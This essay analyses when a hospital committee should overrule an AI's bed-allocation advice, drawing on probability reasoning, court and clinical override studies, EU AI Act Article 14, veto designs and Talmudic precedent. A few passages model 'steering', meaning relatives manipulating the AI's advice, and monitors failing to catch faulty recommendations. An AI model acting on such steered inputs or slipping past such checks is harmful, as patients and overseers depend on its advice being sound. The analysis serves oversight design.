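The committee has used most of its hour. Its members have read the AI's reasons and still disagree with them, and no check has found steering in the AI's choice of Ben. The hospital's rules let the five members who prefer Anna stand by their vote, though the AI's record suggests they are probably wrong. Whether they should overrule the AI depends on how likely it is to be right when it and the committee disagree, and on how bad each mistake would be.

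### The odds in a disagreement

This committee can count its past disagreements with the AI. Most hospitals couldn't, because nobody has scored theirs, but they might have a rough idea of how often each side is right overall. For a yes-or-no question, that is enough for an estimate. Let the AI be right with probability *a* and the committee with probability *h*, and assume that their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and the committee wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*). The committee is right and the AI wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*). So when they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

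*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

A second hospital has the same AI but a weaker committee. The AI is right in 90% of cases and the committee in 70%. Only the AI is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of cases, and only the committee is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The AI is therefore right in 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of the disagreements.

The committee deciding about Anna and Ben is right in 80% of cases, so the formula again gives a 69% chance that the AI is right when they disagree. In the hospital's actual record, the AI was right in 75% of disagreements. The figures differ because the AI and the committee tended to make mistakes on the same cases. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed in 26 of 100 cases, with the AI right in 18 and the committee in 8. They actually disagreed in only 20, with the AI right in 15 and the committee in 5. The AI leads by ten cases either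 way, but ten is a larger share of 20 than of 26. People and an AI trained on human writing probably share some mistakes, so the formula may often understate the chance that the AI is right when they disagree.

### Steering and unequal harms

Steering lowers *a*. Suppose someone has steered a fifth of the advice, and steered advice is right half the time. Half is a fair guess for relatives who always push for their own patient, who will sometimes deserve the bed. Then *a* falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the AI at the second hospital is right in only 66% of disagreements.

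But relatives who could predict the AI's choice would interfere only when it was going to choose the other patient, and they would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. If steered advice is always wrong, the AI is no more accurate than the weaker committee once about 22% of its advice is steered, because 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.70.

Wrongly following the AI may also do more or less harm than wrongly overruling it. If the AI is right with probability *p*, overruling it is a mistake with probability *p* and following it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. The committee should therefore overrule only if wrongly following the AI would be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as wrongly overruling it. The table gives that threshold for both committees.

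| Steering | AI's accuracy | 70% committee: AI right in a disagreement | Threshold | 80% committee: AI right in a disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 79% | 3.9 | 69% | 2.3 |
| A fifth steered, right half the time | 82% | 66% | 2.0 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 11% steered, always wrong | 80% | 63% | 1.7 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 22% steered, always wrong | 70% | 50% | 1.0 | 37% | 0.6 |

If the committee deciding about Anna and Ben uses its record instead of the formula, its threshold is 3. Either mistake would result in a patient's death, so the harms look roughly equal and the committee should choose Ben. A member might object that wrongly denying Anna the bed is worse, because it also leaves two small children without a mother. She may take the children into account, but to overrule the AI on this ground she would have to think that wrongly denying Anna the bed is three times as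 bad as wrongly denying it to Ben. As with the choice of relevant past cases, she should settle on a ratio before she hears the verdict.

In other cases the harms clearly differ. Suppose the AI advises switching off a patient's ventilator tonight and the committee would rather wait until morning. If the AI is wrong, following it kills someone who should have lived, whereas wrongly waiting means one more night of treatment. It is easy to defend counting the first harm as four times as bad as the second, so the committee could reasonably wait even though the AI is probably right.

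### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest weakness is the calibration problem, which makes *a* hard to measure for moral questions. If the reviewers wrongly sided with the AI in just five of the 20 disagreements, perhaps because they also give too little weight to children, the true tally would be ten each and the AI would have no advantage.

The formula also treats every case as average. A committee that votes seven to none is probably more reliable than one that votes five to two, and an AI may be better at some kinds of case than others. The formula doesn't allow for a third option either. Before choosing between Anna and Ben, somebody should spend part of the hour phoning other hospitals to look for a bed, since that could save both patients.

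Standing doesn't appear in the formula either, because the right to decide isn't a probability. The hospital's rules give the decision to the committee whether *a* is 0.6 or 0.99. One could try to include standing as a penalty for letting a machine decide, but a committee that takes good advice is still making the decision. Members can use the calculation to work out how to use their right, but not to determine whether they should have it.

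### The Ran's argument when mistakes are common

The Ran thought a rare mistake was worth accepting for the sake of a settled law. In the sermon that Torah in Motion translates, he says the sages might err only "in a remarkable and strange situation". The second hospital's committee errs much more often. In 1,000 decisions, it and the AI would disagree 340 times, and the AI would be right in 270 of them. Always overruling the AI would therefore cause 270 mistakes and prevent 70.

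A rate of 270 in 1,000 is not rare. Someone who defends the rule on the Ran's grounds must show that its benefits outweigh a net 200 extra mistakes, some of which will be fatal. The Ran feared that disagreement would split the Torah in two, but a hospital committee that takes advice from an AI faces no comparable danger, since it still issues one decision.

His argument holds when the committee is very good, because always overruling the AI can't preserve more mistakes than the committee makes. If the committee were right 99.9% of the time, as in Bednarsh's illustration of the sages, the rule would let through at most one mistake per 1,000 decisions, even if the AI were infallible. The argument therefore depends on how rarely the committee is wrong, and a better adviser doesn't by itself defeat it. But it is a poor defence of the rule when the committee is wrong in a fifth or a third of its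 cases.

### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the members, they might do best to ignore their own view altogether. The philosopher Benjamin Lange examines this position, called preemptionism, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. The main support for preemptionism is the track-record argument, which holds that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict will lower your accuracy towards what you would achieve alone.

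Lange objects that even a superior AI can miss something its user knows. People who have seen it succeed many times may assume it has already considered their reasons, and an AI's answer often lacks the signs of hesitation that would warn them to doubt a human expert. If the AI gives no reasons, a user who discards her own to follow it has no reasons left.

His own total-evidence view still tells users to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

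- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The two views often recommend the same action. If the committee knows only that it voted for Anna and that the AI is right in three of every four disagreements, weighing all the evidence still favors Ben. The views differ when the members know more, for instance that they are unusually reliable in some cases. Suppose the second hospital's committee feels certain in 100 of its 1,000 cases and is right in 97 of those, while the AI is right in 90 of them, its usual rate. If the committee's mistakes and the AI's are independent, overruling the AI only when the members feel certain would prevent about 10 mistakes and cause about 3.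 Total mistakes would fall from 100 under complete deference to 93.

Preemptionism would forgo this improvement, but the improvement depends on how often the members are right when they are certain. If they were right in only 80 of the 100 cases, the same policy would prevent 8 mistakes and cause 18. If the mistakes are independent and equally harmful, overruling helps only on the kinds of case where the people are more accurate than the AI, and a committee can't know which those are unless it has checked.

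Lange's fourth condition is the most likely to matter at the hospital. Suppose Anna's sister phones to say she can't take the children after all, and nobody has told the AI. The members should tell it the new fact and ask again, as Lange also suggests, just as they should if they find a mistake in its reasons. If the answer stays the same, they need grounds for thinking they weigh the fact better than the AI does.

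Lange also argues that his view makes people keep up their skills, because they have to watch for reasons to withhold deference. That seems too hopeful if the system is usually right, because members who almost never find a reason to refuse may stop looking. They would still need to practise on past cases.

### Whether people improve decisions by overruling algorithms

On a yes-or-no question where both mistakes are equally bad, being able to overrule the advice improves decisions only if people are right more than half the time they do so. Studies in courts and clinics have found that people often fall below that rate.

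The best evidence comes from bail judges in an American city. Between 2016 and 2020, an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges could ignore it. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The paper estimates that the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if each judge had released the same share of defendants but the algorithm had chosen which ones.

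*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, finds that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges put more weight on facts the algorithm ignored, such as drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After they heard that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a violent felony while on release, their release rate fell in the following work periods, by about 12 percentage points at its lowest.

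*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports a randomised trial in another court. Judges who saw an algorithm's advice followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates were not measurably different from those of judges who didn't see it. The tool made more errors than the judges did, which helps explain the result, since overruling a weak adviser does no damage. Together, the two studies suggest that the value of an override depends on whether the person or the adviser is more accurate, as the formula predicts.

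Studies of doctors support the same conclusion. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors to diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and three months later with an AI's suggestions. The AI got the main diagnosis right in 95% of the images. The professors of ear medicine were right in 78.7% alone and 89.7% with the AI, while senior trainees improved from 65.0% to 93.8%.

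The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted its suggestion, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. The professors rejected it most often and scored lower than the senior trainees. But they had only a minute for each image, and the AI's suggestions came with no explanation or confidence estimate.

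Other medical studies show that whether to overrule an AI depends heavily on the doctor and the tool. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior trainees but only 55% of those with consultants. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* used X-rays of children with brittle bones. The majority of radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases and were right in 76 of them, so a rule against overruling that AI would have harmed the children.

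People can also fail to overrule advice when they should. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* looked at consultations in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Doctors who saw the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for doctors who had not seen it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reminder that members who follow bad advice may not notice anything wrong.

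The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human checks, so the exact figures may contain errors.

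An older meta-analysis by the same researchers helps explain the loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis's results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Adding a human veto to a superior adviser therefore tends to reduce accuracy, at least on tasks that researchers can score.

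These numbers don't apply directly to moral questions. Researchers can count missed court dates and new arrests in a bail study, and they can check a reading of an ear image against a diagnosis that two specialists agreed on. Even in bail cases, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. At the hospital, watching what happens to Ben afterwards wouldn't show whether he should have had the bed.

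The bail researchers also set aside differences in values. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removed the question of how much risk is acceptable and tested only who predicted misconduct better. The committee and the AI disagree about how much Anna's children should count, which is the kind of difference the researchers set aside. A committee could predict poorly and still have sound views about fairness.

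The way overrides go wrong does carry over. A member who has just met Anna's children may react as the weaker judges did to a frightening case. Another may have learned something relevant that isn't in the file, as the better judges did. The studies give the committee good reason to ask which of these is behind its vote, but they don't show how likely each one is.

### What European law requires

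The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to overrule AI systems that it classes as high-risk because they could seriously affect health, safety or basic rights. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, developers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

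The Article also requires that the overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other bodily features, it requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

None of this specifies when the overseers should overrule the advice. A committee that rejected good advice every night would still have the power to overrule that Article 14 requires. The duty about automation bias covers only over-reliance, but the bail judges and ear specialists lost accuracy by relying on the machine too little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on developers, since a system's design and the setting in which people use it can both cause over-reliance.

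These rules don't apply yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, recruitment and the administration of justice. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it.

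The example doesn't give enough detail to settle whether the hospital's adviser would be covered. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI that controls access to essential public services as high-risk, and a system that helps allocate intensive-care beds seems close to that. It might also count as a medical device. Either way, a hospital setting up such a system now would have to design its own rules for overriding it.

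### Four designs for a veto

A hospital could let its committee overrule the AI freely, require written reasons for overruling it, send each disagreement to a second panel, or consult the AI only when the committee is tied. The table shows how many mistakes the second hospital would make in 1,000 decisions under each arrangement. The figures assume that all mistakes are independent, and how well people would use each arrangement is a guess.

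| Design | How the hospital uses it | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | The AI's advice always prevails | 100 |
| Free veto | The committee overrules in every disagreement | 300 |
| Free veto | It overrules in one disagreement in five, at random | 140 |
| Veto with written reasons | It overrules equally often, and 60% of its overrides are right | 86 |
| Delay and second review | A new panel, as good as the first, settles every disagreement without knowing who chose what | 132 |
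| AI as tie-breaker | The AI decides only 100 tied cases, which the committee would otherwise settle by tossing a coin | 260 |

A free veto is the simplest design, and it protects patients from a faulty or corrupted AI as long as the members notice the fault. They may miss it, though. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervening could have helped most.

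Requiring written reasons should help if it makes members look for a specific defect in the AI's advice, but it might just discourage overrides. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges made 30–40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. That is another argument for asking members who follow the AI to write down their reasons too.

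Public scrutiny doesn't seem to be enough either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. The threat of public blame for a bad outcome can't replace a blind review of the committee's cases.

In a survey in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, heart specialists said they would mostly respond to a disagreement by ordering more tests, and many would ask a colleague. More tests won't settle how much children should count, but a second panel can help. At the hospital with one bed left, the odds based on the record are three to one for Ben. If an independent panel that is right 80% of the time also chose Anna, the odds would become four to three in her favour, and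 the committee could reasonably overrule the AI.

At the second hospital, where each panel is right only 70% of the time, the AI would still have a 62% chance of being right after two panels had rejected its advice. Real panels are also unlikely to be independent, because their members have similar training and read the same file. A review takes time too, so a hospital that wanted one tonight would have needed a second panel on call.

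Using the AI only to break ties stays closest to the tradition, because the Tosafists gave the same role to the voice that favoured Hillel's school. But it prevents few mistakes, because most wrong decisions don't come from tied votes. With seven members present, this committee can't tie unless somebody abstains. Tie-breaking also means consulting the AI on the closest cases, and in the experiments with reworded quarrels, models changed their verdicts most often when the case was unclear.

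For decisions like this one, the best arrangement is probably a veto with written reasons, plus a second panel when there is time to call one. Tonight the hospital has only a free veto. The AI has passed the checks for steering, nobody has found a relevant fact that it lacks, and neither mistake is three times as bad as the other. If no other hospital has a bed, the members should vote again and give this bed to Ben. If five of them still vote for Anna, she gets the bed because the rules make it their decision, but they would probably be wronging Ben.

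### Rabbi Eliezer's ostracism and the value of a file

The end of the oven story shows how badly people can treat a view they have overruled. In Posen Library's translation, the sages gathered everything that Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure, burned it, and then ostracized him. His student Rabbi Akiva volunteered to tell him, fearing that Eliezer might destroy the world if a less tactful messenger brought the news. Akiva dressed in black, sat at a distance and told Eliezer that his colleagues seemed to be keeping away from him.

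Rabbi Eliezer tore his clothes, sat on the ground and wept. The world lost a third of its olives, wheat and barley, and whatever he looked at burned. A great wave rose against a ship carrying Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court. Rabban Gamaliel protested that he had acted for God's honour, to stop disputes from multiplying in Israel, and the sea grew calm.

That didn't save Rabban Gamaliel for long. His sister, Imma Shalom, was married to Rabbi Eliezer, and she kept her husband from saying a prayer in which he might express his grief. One day she failed to stop him, and her brother died. She explained that heaven's gates for victims of mistreatment stay open even when its other gates are locked.

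In the story, these disasters follow from what the sages did to the man after the ruling on the oven, not from the ruling itself, at which God had smiled. The sages had a good reason for treating him this way, the fear of endless disputes, but it calmed the sea only for a time. A group may therefore be entitled to decide against someone and still do wrong by shutting him out.

There is no evidence that overruling an AI hurts it as the ban hurt Rabbi Eliezer. The people closest to his position are the two members who voted for Ben from the start, and the committee should not punish them for agreeing with the AI. But a hospital could still repeat the burning of the objects he had declared pure, by deleting advice it had rejected or no longer consulting an AI that kept disagreeing. That would harm later patients, because nobody could go back and find out which side had been right.

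The rabbis recorded opinions they overruled. The Mishnah explains, in a passage translated in Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot*, that it records one person's view even when the law follows the majority because a later court may accept that view and rely on it. Swanson's *In the Talmud, God admits He’s wrong* points out that the Talmud also preserves Rabbi Eliezer's opinion about the oven, although it sides with the majority.

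Rabbi Judah gave the opposite reason for keeping minority opinions. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*, he wanted people who cited a rejected view as tradition to learn that earlier sages had rejected it. Both reasons support keeping a file. If the committee overrules the AI, a later committee may find that the advice for Ben was right, or it may meet the same argument again and want to know why its predecessors rejected it.

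The sin-offering for a mistaken ruling normally falls on the high court alone. But in a passage that Torah in Motion quotes, Maimonides says that if one judge knew of the mistake and told the others, and they outvoted him, the court is exempt and each person who acted on the ruling must bring an offering. Recording the warning is worthwhile even if we don't assign blame this way, because a mistake that somebody pointed out beforehand is different from one that nobody foresaw.

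The file should also show where each opinion came from. In the Mishnah, Akavia ben Mehalalel refused to give up four rulings even when his colleagues offered to make him head of the court. On his deathbed he told his son to give them up. Akavia and his opponents had each heard their views from a majority of their teachers, but his son had heard Akavia's view only from Akavia himself. Similarly, if three later AIs learned to favour Ben from the first one's advice, a committee that saw only the four verdicts would count one opinion four times.

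Above all, a hospital that discards overruled advice can't tell whether its vetoes help. We can put the odds at three to one in Ben's favour only because somebody recorded both answers in the 20 earlier disagreements. Whichever patient gets the bed, tonight's file should include the AI's case for Ben and the members' case for Anna, so that reviewers can later judge the disagreement without knowing which side prevailed.
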